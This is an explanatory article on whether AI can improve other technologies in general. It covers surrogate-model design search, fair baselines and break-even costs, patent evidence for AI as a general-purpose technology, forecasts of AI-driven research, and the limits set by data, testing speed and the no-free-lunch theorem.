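# Does AI improve other technologies in general, and what limits the improvement?

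## What it means for AI to improve another technology

Engineers increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to improve other technologies. Most of this work relies on machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a person. People have used it to lay out computer chips, forecast the weather and look for medicines. People still disagree about whether these results show that AI can improve other technologies in general, and about what stops it where it fails.

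A modest example of AI improving another technology is a concrete mix for a data centre in Rosemount, Minnesota. The technology company Meta, the supplier Amrize and researchers at the University of Illinois used a machine-learning model to choose the proportions of its ingredients. Meta (2026) reports that the mix reached full structural strength 43% sooner than the original formula and lowered the risk of cracking by nearly 10%.

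The target technology is the one that people use AI to improve, such as concrete. Its performance measure is the number they use to judge it, such as the time a slab takes to harden. The baseline is the best result available without the AI method, and only an improvement over that baseline counts as a gain.

### Tool, component or worker

AI can improve another technology in three ways. A rough test for telling them apart is to ask what would happen if someone later switched the AI off.

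As a design tool, AI proposes a better part, recipe or program, which people then make by ordinary means. The slab in Rosemount contains no software, so it would stay just as strong if the AI were switched off. A bad proposal wastes only a test, as long as somebody tests it before building.

When AI is a working component of a technology, it does part of the job every time the technology runs. A learned weather model, for example, computes the forecast itself. Quadrel, a Pennsylvania company that sells software to concrete producers, has built Meta's models into daily quality control, where they inform decisions about ordinary batches. A component's errors can reach the user directly, and running it costs money for as long as the technology is in use.

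When AI acts as a researcher, it plans and carries out the development of another technology. *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing Systems* (2026) describes a group of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps, which run simulations, correct their own failed commands and rank the resulting designs. Switching the agents off would stop the search for new designs but leave finished ones intact. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), surveying their field in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, still leave people to choose the goals and validate the results.

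These roles overlap in practice, since an AI research worker will often pick up an AI design tool.

### Searching with a surrogate model

Design needs an evaluator, which is a program or experiment that scores a proposed design. For concrete it is a press that crushes a cured sample. For a car body it is usually a simulator, a program that computes how a physical system behaves from known equations. Good evaluators tend to be slow. A surrogate model is a learned model that imitates the slow evaluator at much lower cost, and engineers use it to decide which designs deserve a slow test. The loop runs like this:

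1. Collect scored examples. For the current concrete model, Baten, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *BOxCrete*, cast 123 mixes and took 533 strength measurements at ages from 1 to 28 days.
2. Fit the surrogate to the examples, so that it predicts scores for designs nobody has tested. Known facts can help. In an earlier stage of the concrete project, Ament, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Sustainable Concrete via Bayesian Optimization*, added artificial data points to teach the model that freshly poured concrete has no strength.
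3. Let the surrogate score a very large number of untested candidates, and rank them.
4. Test the best few with the evaluator.
5. Add the results to the examples, refit, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The concrete project used a version of this loop called Bayesian optimisation. Its surrogate attaches a margin of error to each prediction, so the search can test some mixes that look good and others whose predictions are uncertain. As Baten and colleagues added data over six phases, the margins shrank from roughly 800–2,400 pounds per square inch (psi) to 200–1,300 psi. According to Meta (2025), the loop produced mixes at Amrize's plant that outperformed standard low-carbon formulas within two rounds, with minor adjustments by people.

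Suppose a part has 10 settings, such as wall thicknesses and angles, and each can take 10 values. That makes ten billion possible designs. Simulating one takes an hour, so simulating them all would take more than a million years. The engineers have time for only 500 runs, about three weeks of computing.

Testing designs at random can work fairly well. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of laboratories where a program picks the experiments and machines perform them, gives a formula for how well it works: the best of *n* random tries typically beats a share *s* of all designs, where *s* to the power *n* equals one half. For 500 tries, *s* is 0.9986, so the best design found is typically in the top 0.14%. If there are 10 billion possible designs, about 14 million are still better than that one.

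Now suppose the engineers spend 300 runs on well-spread designs and fit a surrogate that needs a millisecond per design. It can score ten million random candidates in under three hours, which would take the simulator 1,100 years. The engineers simulate the top 40 and refit the surrogate, and they do this five times, using the remaining 200 runs. If the surrogate ranked candidates perfectly, the first round alone would find a design that only about 700 others beat.

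No surrogate ranks perfectly, so suppose that the designs score 100 points on average and spread around that in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose also that the surrogate's errors average zero, have a standard deviation of 5 and bear no relation to how good a design is. Typical results for one round would then be:

| Design | Score |
|---|---|
| Best of 500 random simulations | 130 |
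| Surrogate's top candidate out of ten million, as predicted | 159 |
| The same candidate, once simulated | 147 |
| Best design actually present among the ten million | 153 |

The surrogate greatly reduces the number of runs needed, since random testing would take more than half a million to reach 147. But its prediction is 12 points too high, even though its errors average zero, because a candidate reaches the top of ten million partly by being good and partly because the surrogate overestimated it by chance. Ranking more candidates makes the overestimate larger. Step 4 of the loop is meant to catch it.

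A surrogate's real errors are less regular than a bell curve. They cluster where examples are scarce, often at the edges of the permitted range, where an optimiser tends to search. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (Yeh, 2026) reports a close counterpart of the invented example on power modules, the switching units in electric vehicles. The starting data came from 60 simulations of about 2.9 hours each, and every search then made 20,000 surrogate evaluations. When Yeh simulated the chosen designs, the warping predictions were accurate to within about 1%, but the surrogate had understated the stress in the ceramic layer by up to 26%. Two rounds of adding the new results to the data cut that error to between 1% and 10%. Warping improved by 4.8%, but no confirmed design had lower ceramic stress than the best of the original 60. Yeh treats the stress figures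 as indicative because they shift with the fineness of the simulation's mesh.

*HFORD* (2026), on the design of tiny inductors for chips, calls this problem the "optimization illusion" and notes that it occurs even when the surrogate does well on held-out test examples. In *EngiBench* (2025), surrogates' predictions for the power-electronics circuits they ranked best differed sharply from the circuit simulator's results. Surrogates can also fail on unfamiliar designs. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) reports a car-body surrogate that did far worse on a new sedan than guessing the average. After the surrogate was adapted to the sedan, which required more slow tests, it led to a shape with 7.4% less drag, which a full flow simulation confirmed.

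The invented part also overstates the method's benefit, because it implies that the method cuts the number of experiments about a thousandfold. Adesiji and colleagues found that guided search cut the number by a factor of between 1.3 and 100, with a median of 6. An error of only 5 points after 300 examples was also a generous assumption. Many real benchmarks involve only three or four settings, where random search does comparatively well. Guided search's advantage in quality peaked early, at around 10 to 20 experiments per setting, and then shrank as random search caught up.

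### What a fair claim needs

A claim that AI has improved another technology should include a performance measure, a strong baseline, a test in real use and an account of what the AI cost, though few claims include all four.

It can even be unclear what was measured. Meta describes the 43% as time to full structural strength, while Amrize describes it as a gain in early strength. The trade publication ENR more specifically reports it as the time to reach 4,000 psi. These may all be the same measurement, but anyone trying to reproduce the result would need to know whether they are. A single figure can also leave out a tradeoff, since low-carbon concrete usually hardens more slowly. The other reported figures help check for one. ENR reports 35% less embodied carbon (the emissions from making the material), and Amrize says the cost is about the same as before.

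Most exaggeration of AI's benefits comes from the choice of baseline. Meta compared its mixes with the original formula and with standard low-carbon ones, which are real alternatives, but it doesn't report what Amrize's engineers would have achieved with the same number of extra laboratory tests and no model. The sixfold median above has a similar weakness, because most of those studies compared guided search with random sampling, and competent chemists don't choose experiments at random. One experiment that Adesiji and colleagues describe used a tougher baseline, comparing Bayesian optimisation with 50 expert chemists on the yield of a reaction. The chemists were ahead by 15% over the first five experiments. The optimiser had overtaken them by the fifteenth, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

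*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) sets out two rules for comparing learned substitutes for simulators with conventional solvers. The first is to compare them at equal accuracy or equal running time. A conventional solver runs faster on a coarser grid, so a rough learned model that beats a solver at its most precise setting may be no faster than that solver at the same accuracy. The second rule is to compare with an efficient conventional method. Of 76 papers on fluid-related equations that claimed to beat a conventional solver, 60 broke at least one rule. McGreivy and Hakim redid ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the conventional method won in seven.

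Then there is the bill for the AI. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, express it as a break-even point:

*uses needed = (cost of training data + cost of training) ÷ (cost of one simulation − cost of one surrogate query)*

For the invented part, the surrogate takes 500 hours of simulation and perhaps 5 hours of training to build, and each query saves almost one hour, so it breaks even after about 505 uses. However fast a surrogate is, it saves time overall only if it replaces more simulations than were run to train it. The ten million queries in the example don't count as ten million simulations saved, because nobody would have run that many. For a design search, it makes more sense to ask which method finds the better design in the same total computing time.

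A reported speedup can shrink considerably when the time spent generating data and training the model is included. Huang and colleagues give the example of the original paper on the Fourier neural operator, a well-known type of learned solver, which answered a single query 440 times faster than the conventional solver. For the 30,000 queries in the paper's own application, the learned solver took about 12 hours in total, almost all of it for data generation and training. The conventional solver took 18 hours, so the overall speedup was 1.5 times.

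Learned solvers make up for the compute used to build them after fewer uses when they replace more demanding simulations. Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026) found in *Breakeven complexity* that this took hundreds of thousands of uses on simple test equations, but typically only a few thousand on flow past several obstacles, which takes much more compute to simulate. *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (2026) leaves data and training out of the comparison and still identifies problems on which the conventional solver needs less compute to reach a given accuracy.

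A test in real use matters because the evaluator only approximates real use. Yeh's simulator was off by 15% to 34% from the measured warping of a physical module, depending on the manufacturing stage, so a simulated improvement of 4.8% is a reason to build the new module and measure it. The concrete mix was tested beyond the laboratory, first in trial slabs, to see whether workers could place and finish it, and then in a section of a slab in a working building.

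Measuring improvement in real use also means timing the whole program. If a surrogate replaces a calculation that takes up 20% of a program's running time, the program can run at most 1.25 times as fast, even if the surrogate takes no time. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) tested such a replacement inside a complete simulation, at the same level of detail, and got a negative result. Its literature search found no published case in which replacing a minor part of a program had produced a measured speedup of the whole.

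### Bottlenecks, headroom and three views

A bottleneck is a step that determines the pace or result of a whole process, however much the other steps improve. Builders commonly specify concrete by its strength after 28 days, and as Ament and colleagues point out, that measurement cannot be shortened. Six consecutive rounds of testing therefore take 24 weeks, with or without an AI model. Meta's method offers a better starting point and reduces the number of tests, but the company acknowledges that it does not change laboratory validation, field trials, engineering sign-off or code compliance.

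Headroom is the ratio of the best performance physics allows to the performance reached today. A technology with a headroom of 1.2 can improve by at most 20%, however good the search is, while one with a headroom of 1,000 can improve by up to a factor of 1,000.

People who study the question fall roughly into three camps. The first holds that AI can improve almost any technology because it is both a general-purpose technology (widely used, still improving and leading to further inventions) and a method of invention that makes research more productive. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues see suggestive evidence that generative AI is both. The second camp expects AI to help only where there are data to learn from and a quick way to test what it proposes. The third holds that technologies are seldom held back by a lack of better designs,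 so even excellent designs change little while manufacturing, trials or approval limit the speed of progress.

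## The view that AI can improve almost any technology

People who expect AI to improve almost any technology seldom argue field by field. They start from what inventors in every field have in common, and the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Much of technical progress consists of searching through possibilities and predicting which ones will work.
2. Programs that learn from data make searching and predicting cheaper.
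3. Inventors search and predict in every field.
4. One tool can therefore speed up progress in all of them.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) illustrates the argument with Atomwise, a start-up that trained neural networks to predict which molecules would act on a biological target. A neural network is a program that adjusts its weights until its outputs closely match its training examples. Chemists already had conventional software for this, and Atomwise reported that its networks "far surpass" it. The company then applied the same approach to pesticides. No medicine found this way had reached the market when Cockburn and colleagues wrote, so the example is better evidence of the method's breadth than of its results.

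Cockburn and colleagues call classification and prediction "important limiting factors in a variety of research tasks". They expect easier prediction to automate some of the searching that people do now, and to let researchers take on problems they previously had to leave alone, such as finding patterns in the genome that people cannot perceive unaided.

Few people dispute that machine learning makes some predictions easier to make. But the phrase "much of technical progress" in the argument is vague, and could mean four-fifths of an inventor's work or a tenth of it. The conclusion follows either way, but if the share is only a tenth, it guarantees very little improvement. Supporters judge how large the effect could be by looking at earlier inventions that changed many fields at once.

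### Electric motors, hybrid corn and deep learning

In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology as one that is widely used, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions in the sectors that use it. The electric motor is a standard example because it changed factories, farms, shops and house-building.

The marks reinforce one another. Better motors made it worthwhile to redesign factories around them, and owners who did so bought more motors, which paid for further improvement. This cycle can stall. An owner who works out a new layout bears the whole cost, while motor makers and rival owners get much of the benefit, so too few owners may try.

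The idea of a method of invention, which makes research more productive, is older. In 1925 the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called "the invention of the method of invention" the greatest invention of the nineteenth century. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches applied the idea to hybrid corn. Double-cross hybridisation, in which breeders crossed inbred lines and then crossed the offspring, gave them a repeatable way to breed a superior variety for each locality. Lenses, another of Cockburn and colleagues' examples, helped people to see through spectacles and also made whole new fields of science possible through microscopes and telescopes.

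An invention can have either property without the other. The table combines examples from Cockburn and colleagues with others from Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, has both properties, according to both sources.

| | Not a method of invention | Method of invention |
|---|---|---|
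| Narrow use | Bessemer converter (for making steel), industrial robots | Hybrid corn, genetically engineered laboratory mice |
| General-purpose | Steam power, electricity | Computing, deep learning |

The distinction matters because a good product raises performance once, while a good method can raise the rate at which performance improves. Suppose a technology gets 2% better each year. A new product makes it 10% better immediately, after which it goes back to improving at 2% a year. A new method of invention adds nothing at first but raises the rate to 3%. The gain from the method matches the gain from the product after about ten years. After fifty years, the method has made the technology 63% better than it would otherwise have been, compared with 10% for the product.

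A narrow method raises the rate of discovery in one field, while a general-purpose method raises it in many and, because it keeps improving, may raise it again. If a method quickly uses up the easy discoveries, though, the higher rate doesn't last, and the method's effect is closer to that of a single good product.

Supporters also expect AI to take effect sooner than earlier inventions of this kind. Bontadini and colleagues note that steam engines took about a century to reach 4% of economic output, a share that software production has already reached in some economies.

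### How generative AI measures up

Baily and colleagues check whether generative AI, which produces text, images or code, has each characteristic of a general-purpose technology. Many of their figures also cover other kinds of AI.

Estimates of how widely AI has spread vary greatly. In the US Census Bureau's survey of 200,000 firms, about 17% used AI in March 2026. In a McKinsey survey the previous November, 88% did. Baily and colleagues attribute much of the gap to coverage, because the Census sample represents all American firms, few of which are large, while McKinsey's respondents are mostly big corporations. Half of American workers told Gallup in late 2025 that they had used AI at work, but only 13% used it daily. Use also varies by industry. In May 2026, 31% of job advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI skills, compared with 7% across all sectors.

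For continued improvement, Baily and colleagues apply a stricter test than benchmark scores. A model that does better only because its maker spent more on it doesn't count, since productivity rises only when people get more from the same spending. AI still does well on this test, and the evidence for continued improvement is firmer than for the other two marks. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. Chips also gave more computing for the money. A $349 graphics processor in 2007 performed 0.3 trillion operations a second, while a $299 one in 2024 performed 15.1 trillion, nearly sixty times as many per dollar.

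Their list also includes chat interfaces, programming assistants, kits for connecting models to robots, and agents that handle medical paperwork. They also mention tuning production lines and predicting when machines will need maintenance. Most of the list is software built around an AI model, which fits the definition but is weak evidence that AI can improve alloys or engines.

To judge whether generative AI is a method of invention, Baily and colleagues look at four parts of research: observation, analysis, communication and organisation. A model can fill in the damaged parts of a telescope image, for instance, or draft a grant application. They concede that drafting may save no time once someone has checked and edited the result. Their broader evidence comes from three indicators:

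- An index of AI-related US patents began to climb in 2018, soon reached a level 50% higher and has stayed there since 2019.
- Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI within ten words of terms such as "research" or "discover" on conference calls.
- Scientists use Anthropic's Claude model far more than their share of the workforce would suggest, almost as intensively as programmers do.

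None of these indicators measures a gain over a baseline. The patents are for inventions in AI rather than inventions made with its help, and their number rose several years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. An executive who mentions AI and research together may be describing a plan. The usage data are more persuasive, because scientists presumably wouldn't keep using something that never helped, but the data don't show how much it helped.

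Baily and colleagues still expect a noteworthy rise in productivity, though they think its size and timing could vary widely. Among the five obstacles they list, firms may not reorganise to make good use of AI, and the complementary investments that a general-purpose technology needs can take decades. Engineers had the transistor by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity from information technology came some fifty years later. Companies are also investing in data centres that are hard to repurpose, which will prove costly if demand falls short.

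The fourth headwind, and the one most relevant to invention, is that generative models may not learn the underlying structure of what they describe. Researchers disagree about whether they do or whether they learn only a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb. Baily and colleagues argue that without a model of the underlying structure, AI could not state fundamental laws. Finally, earlier machine learning already contributes to productivity growth, and its contribution may be fading. Generative AI might have to match that contribution just to keep growth at its present rate.

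### What patents show about breadth

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) examines US patents from 1990 to 2019 to see whether those on AI have the three marks of a general purpose technology. It compares four definitions of an AI patent, including one from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and one from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO).

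| Definition | What makes it an AI patent | Patents | Average yearly growth | Generality index | Other fields citing an average patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Terms such as "neural network" or "robot" in the text | 67,187 | 16% | 0.76 | 2.15 |
| Science citations | A citation to at least one AI research paper | 178,004 | 15% | 0.73 | 1.83 |
| WIPO | Classification codes, keywords or both | 158,652 | 14% | 0.72 | 1.82 |
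| USPTO | The verdict of a machine-learning classifier | 595,047 | 13% | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| All US patents, for comparison | | | 5% | 0.82 | 1.27 |

The four definitions pick out very different inventions. Only 1.4% of the patents that count as AI under at least one definition count under all four, according to *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2025), the later journal version of the study. Yet Hötte and colleagues find the characteristics of a general-purpose technology under every definition, though more strongly under some than others, so the result doesn't depend on one contestable list of patents.

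The generality index is meant to capture how widely other inventors use a group of patents. When a later patent cites an earlier one, Hötte and colleagues take this as a sign that the later invention drew on it. They sort the citations by the broad field of the citing patent, such as chemistry or electricity, and leave out citations from within the same field. They then calculate:

*generality = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)*

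Each *s* is the share of citations that comes from one field. If all the citations come from a single field, the index is 0. If half come from one field, 30% from another and 20% from a third, the index is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or 0.62. Four fields with equal shares give 0.75. The keyword patents have an index of 0.76, about what they would have if slightly more than four fields cited them equally.

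By this index, AI patents are less general than US patents as a whole, which score 0.82. But the set of all patents contains inventions of every kind, so citations to it come from all fields. It is fairer to count the fields that cite an average patent, and by that measure AI patents are more general under all four definitions.

Even this count doesn't single out general-purpose technologies. Patents on climate technologies, a mixed category that includes buildings and energy supply, average 1.99 citing fields, more than AI patents do under three of the four definitions. A category can score well because it contains many different inventions, even if none of them is useful everywhere.

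The evidence that AI combines with other technologies is weaker. Hötte and colleagues count the broad fields to which each patent belongs. AI patents average between 1.27 and 1.40 fields, depending on how AI is defined, compared with 1.36 for the average US patent. AI's reach looks broader when they consider the patents together. By 2019, even the small set of AI patents identified by keyword touched almost 90% of the 136 classes in a finer classification. They also warn that anyone who wants to make AI look like a strong general-purpose technology can do so by choosing the keyword definition.

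A more basic limitation is that citations don't measure whether AI improved a technology. A patent on a car with a learned vision system may cite AI patents even if the car is no safer than its rivals, and a patent may also cite earlier work to show what is new in its own legal claim. Meanwhile, a chemist who uses a learned model to find a new alloy may have no reason to cite an AI patent. The index therefore gives some indication of AI's use as a component of other inventions but reflects very little of its use as a method of invention. The data also stop in 2019, before most of the tools that Baily and colleagues discuss existed.

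### The objection that AI is a system

*Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) argues that economists have wrongly classified AI as a general-purpose technology. In its view, such a technology must have many uses, and firms must also use it widely. AI had many uses, but in Census data for 2017 only 2.8% of American firms were using or testing machine learning. It also had close substitutes. Most firms that adopted it were replacing older software that did the same job, and they could have gone back to that software.

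They would rather call AI a large technical system, like a railway or a telephone network. Such a system consists of many machines, organisations and rules that have to develop together, and the parts that fall behind slow down the rest. AI needs algorithms, computing hardware and data, and each field that uses it needs different things from them. Self-driving cars need accurate algorithms and chips that don't drain the battery. Medical research needs algorithms that can explain their results, along with patient data that privacy rules may make unavailable. If this is right, success in one field doesn't carry over to the next without extra work, and the step from "one tool" to "progress in all fields" is harder than the four-line argument suggests.

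Supporters reply that the adoption figures are now old. The Census surveys of 2017 and 2026 are not strictly comparable, but the rise in adoption from under 3% to about 17% is too large for differences in wording to explain. Supporters also argue that the categories of large technical system and general-purpose technology overlap. Vannuccini and Prytkova count energy supply among the large technical systems, and electricity is a textbook general-purpose technology.

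The best reply starts from Vannuccini and Prytkova's own view that AI takes part directly in inventing and is closer to a method of invention than to a general-purpose technology. A method of invention doesn't need many users to have a wide effect. Comparatively few people bred the hybrid corn that a great many farmers planted. If AI helps a few thousand laboratories find better materials, it hardly matters how many restaurants and law firms have adopted it.

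That still leaves the point about substitutes, which is the baseline problem in another form: laboratories had ways of searching before they had AI.

### AI that does the whole job

The four-line argument was vague about how much of an inventor's work is search and prediction. In a stronger version, AI does all of the work, which avoids the problem. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is probably the best-known statement of this version. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops and sells AI, asks readers to think of AI in biology "not as a method of data analysis, but as a virtual biologist". It would choose the experiments, run them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invent new ways of measuring. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, all working at once.

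Amodei's main claim is that such AI could make biology's key discoveries at least ten times as often. These are mostly general techniques for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. By Amodei's estimate there is about one a year, and together they drive more than half of the progress in biology. The essay gives four reasons for thinking that more intelligence would produce more of them:

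- A very small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which points to skill more than luck or long series of experiments.
- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general.
- Successful projects often began as cheap side projects, so ingenuity seems to have mattered more than money.
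- Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of AI researchers could pursue them at the same time.

Amodei also cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, as a proof of principle, but notes that it is a narrow tool.

The four reasons are sensible, but they are based on looking back at successes. The same people may succeed repeatedly partly because an early success brings them funding, equipment and the best students. CRISPR now looks like an obvious missed opportunity, but bacteria have many other odd features, and nobody knows how many of those a cleverer biologist would have investigated without finding anything useful. The independence of the discoveries is probably the strongest reason, because it only requires AI to be available in much larger numbers, not to have better judgement than people.

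Ten times as many key discoveries would not necessarily mean ten times as much progress. Suppose the key discoveries account for half of biology's progress and the rest continues at its old pace. If the two halves add up, total progress becomes 5.5 times as fast. To get the full factor of ten, Amodei also needs his essay's claim that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from these discoveries.

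On that basis Amodei guesses that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. He does not predict a hundredfold speed-up, with a century of progress in one year, because some discoveries depend on others, experiments take time, and too many things would have to work the first time. He also discusses five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve and expects their strength to vary by field, so his tenfold guess applies to biology rather than to technology in general.

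Others extend the claim to technology as a whole. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts the effects of AI, went further in an interview with Rob Wiblin, saying there is a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 will be as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers.

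Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes another of Cotra's forecasts, in which a vast population of superhuman AI agents invents new technologies and builds its own more powerful successors. A year or two into this process, Cotra expects "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" (machinery built at the scale of molecules).

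Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, separates this forecast into two claims. The first is that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research, which the group finds quite plausible on the evidence so far. The second is that enough highly capable AI workers could then build such technologies within a couple of years. That depends on how hard each technology is to develop, which Epoch AI says almost nobody has tried to work out.

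Epoch AI thinks that people could make useful estimates of the time or resources AI workers would need to develop a technology. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked a success, and the calculation didn't show how long spaceflight would take to achieve. For AI, it proposes choosing one technology, stating how many AI workers there are and what equipment they control, and then making the estimate. It knows of only one public attempt, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. Epoch AI knows of no similar published estimate for Cotra's spacecraft or nanotechnology.

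## The view that AI helps only where there is data and a quick test

The second camp thinks people can tell in advance which technologies AI will improve by looking at how many options each problem has, whether anyone can score them, and what a model could learn from. They expect large gains where these features are favorable and small gains elsewhere, even from very capable AI.

### Three conditions

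The camp's usual criteria come from somebody more optimistic than its members. Demis Hassabis runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. Hassabis's Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), lists three things that make a problem suitable for AI:

- **A huge number of combinations.** The board game Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, and a typical protein could take an estimated 10³⁰⁰ shapes. If there were only a dozen options, people could test them all and AI would have little to add.
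- **A clear objective**, meaning a number to raise or lower. A program can't look for a better design until somebody defines "better". If the number is a poor stand-in for what people want, a powerful search will find designs that score well for the wrong reasons.
- **Plenty of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.** From these a model learns which candidates are plausible, so that the search can skip nearly all the others. Without them the search is almost blind, and every guess costs a real experiment.

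Speed appears in this list only in the word "efficient", but the AI researcher Jason Wei gives it more weight. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, he argues that the easier it is to check answers to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Ideally, everyone agrees on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the results closely track real quality and rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. Designing a new diet is a poor fit, since a diet takes a moment to propose and years to test.

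Four problems show how the conditions apply:

| Problem | Many combinations? | Clear objective? | Data or simulator? | Time for one real test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that sorts five numbers | Yes | Yes: correct, in the fewest steps | Yes: running the program is an exact test | Under a second |
| The shape of a protein | Yes | Yes: match the real shape to within an atom's width | Yes: about 170,000 known structures | Often years |
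| A battery that must last 15 years | Yes | Mostly: capacity left at the end, at an acceptable price | Partly: records of older batteries, and sped-up ageing tests | 15 years |
| A city's transport policy | Yes | No: residents disagree about what to improve | Little: few comparable cities, and simulators that guess how people will react | Years, one policy at a time |

The sorting program is close to an ideal case for AI. Five different numbers can arrive in only 120 orders, so a computer can check almost at once whether a candidate program sorts them all correctly. AI can also help where tests are slow if enough data already exists. Biologists had spent decades working out protein structures before DeepMind trained AlphaFold on them.

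The battery is harder to test quickly. Charged once a day for 15 years, it goes through about 5,500 cycles, which a laboratory could finish in 18 months at ten cycles a day. But batteries also age while they sit unused, and faster cycling doesn't speed that up. Engineers can speed it up with heat, but only by assuming that a hot battery fails in the same way as a cool one. If that assumption is wrong, a search based on their results will find batteries that do well at high temperatures but not necessarily in normal use.

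Transport policy has competing objectives, including shorter journeys, cleaner air, lower fares and quieter streets, and no amount of data can settle how a city should weigh them. AI could still help with a narrower problem, such as timing traffic lights to cut waiting. Many problems can be narrowed in this way until they meet the conditions, but the narrower version may leave out what people cared about most.

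Hassabis doesn't treat the conditions as limits on where AI can help. After discussing search in his lecture, he says that "many problems fit this approach", then conjectures that a learning algorithm on an ordinary computer can efficiently model any pattern found in nature. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he describes the conditions as DeepMind's way of choosing problems for today's techniques. DeepMind also looks for problems whose solution would open up whole branches of research.

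The second camp added the word "only", which is too strong. The concrete project found better mixes despite having little data and slow tests. It had few settings to vary, so it needed little data. It seems better to treat data and quick tests as matters of degree.

The evidence that AI does best where checking is easy is also limited, because researchers know less about how well AI does on other tasks. Wei points out that most benchmarks proposed so far were easy to check and that AI has solved them, but also that a benchmark without most of the properties that make checking easy would struggle to become popular. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues likewise warn in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks favour tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically, and so can both overstate and understate what AI achieves in real use.

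### Why no search method is best at everything

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that any two search methods, including random guessing, perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. People arguing about the limits of AI sometimes cite this result, usually as proof that a universal problem-solver is impossible.

Three designs, A, B and C, can each be good or bad, which makes eight possible worlds. The table shows how many tests an engineer needs to find a good design when trying the three in different orders.

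| World (A, B, C) | Order A, B, C | Order A, C, B | Order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, good, good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| good, good, bad | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| good, bad, good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| good, bad, bad | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| bad, good, good | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| bad, good, bad | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| bad, bad, good | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| bad, bad, bad | none to find | none to find | none to find |
| **Total** | **11** | **11** | **11** |

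The other three orders also total 11. Choosing the next test based on earlier results doesn't help either. If the engineer tests A and finds it bad, four worlds remain. B is good in two of them and C is good in two, so A's failure gives no reason to test one before the other.

In general form, the theorem is:

*Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)*

Here *a₁* and *a₂* are two search methods, *m* is the number of different designs tested, *d* is the list of scores from those tests, and *f* is a problem, which assigns a score to every possible design. The sums run over every possible *f*. The theorem measures search effort by the number of tests, not by computing time.

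Now suppose that A, B and C are versions of one part with a thin, a medium and a thick wall, and that the engineer knows the medium version never differs from both of the others. That rules out two worlds, "good, bad, good" and "bad, good, bad". Over the remaining worlds, the order A, C, B needs 7 tests in total and the order A, B, C needs 8. If the thin version fails, the medium one probably fails too, so it is better to test the thick one next. This advantage depends on ruling out those two worlds, where A, C, B needs 4 tests in total and A, B, C needs 3. If they were included, the two orders would tie.

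The same is true of the invented part with ten billion possible designs. If each design is either good or bad, there are 2 to the power of ten billion possible worlds, and in nearly all of them the good designs are scattered as if by coin tosses. Real parts are more regular, because making a wall slightly thicker usually changes its strength only slightly. A method that relies on this regularity does well on the problems engineers face, although it does badly on scattered worlds. The theorem therefore rules out a method that is best on every conceivable problem, but not one that works on most real problems.

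Wolpert and Macready add a warning that bears on the first camp's argument. Even when a problem has structure, somebody has to know what it is and choose a method that uses it, and success on a few sample problems is poor evidence about others. This may explain why Hassabis asks for data or a simulator, since a learned model gets most of its knowledge of the structure from them.

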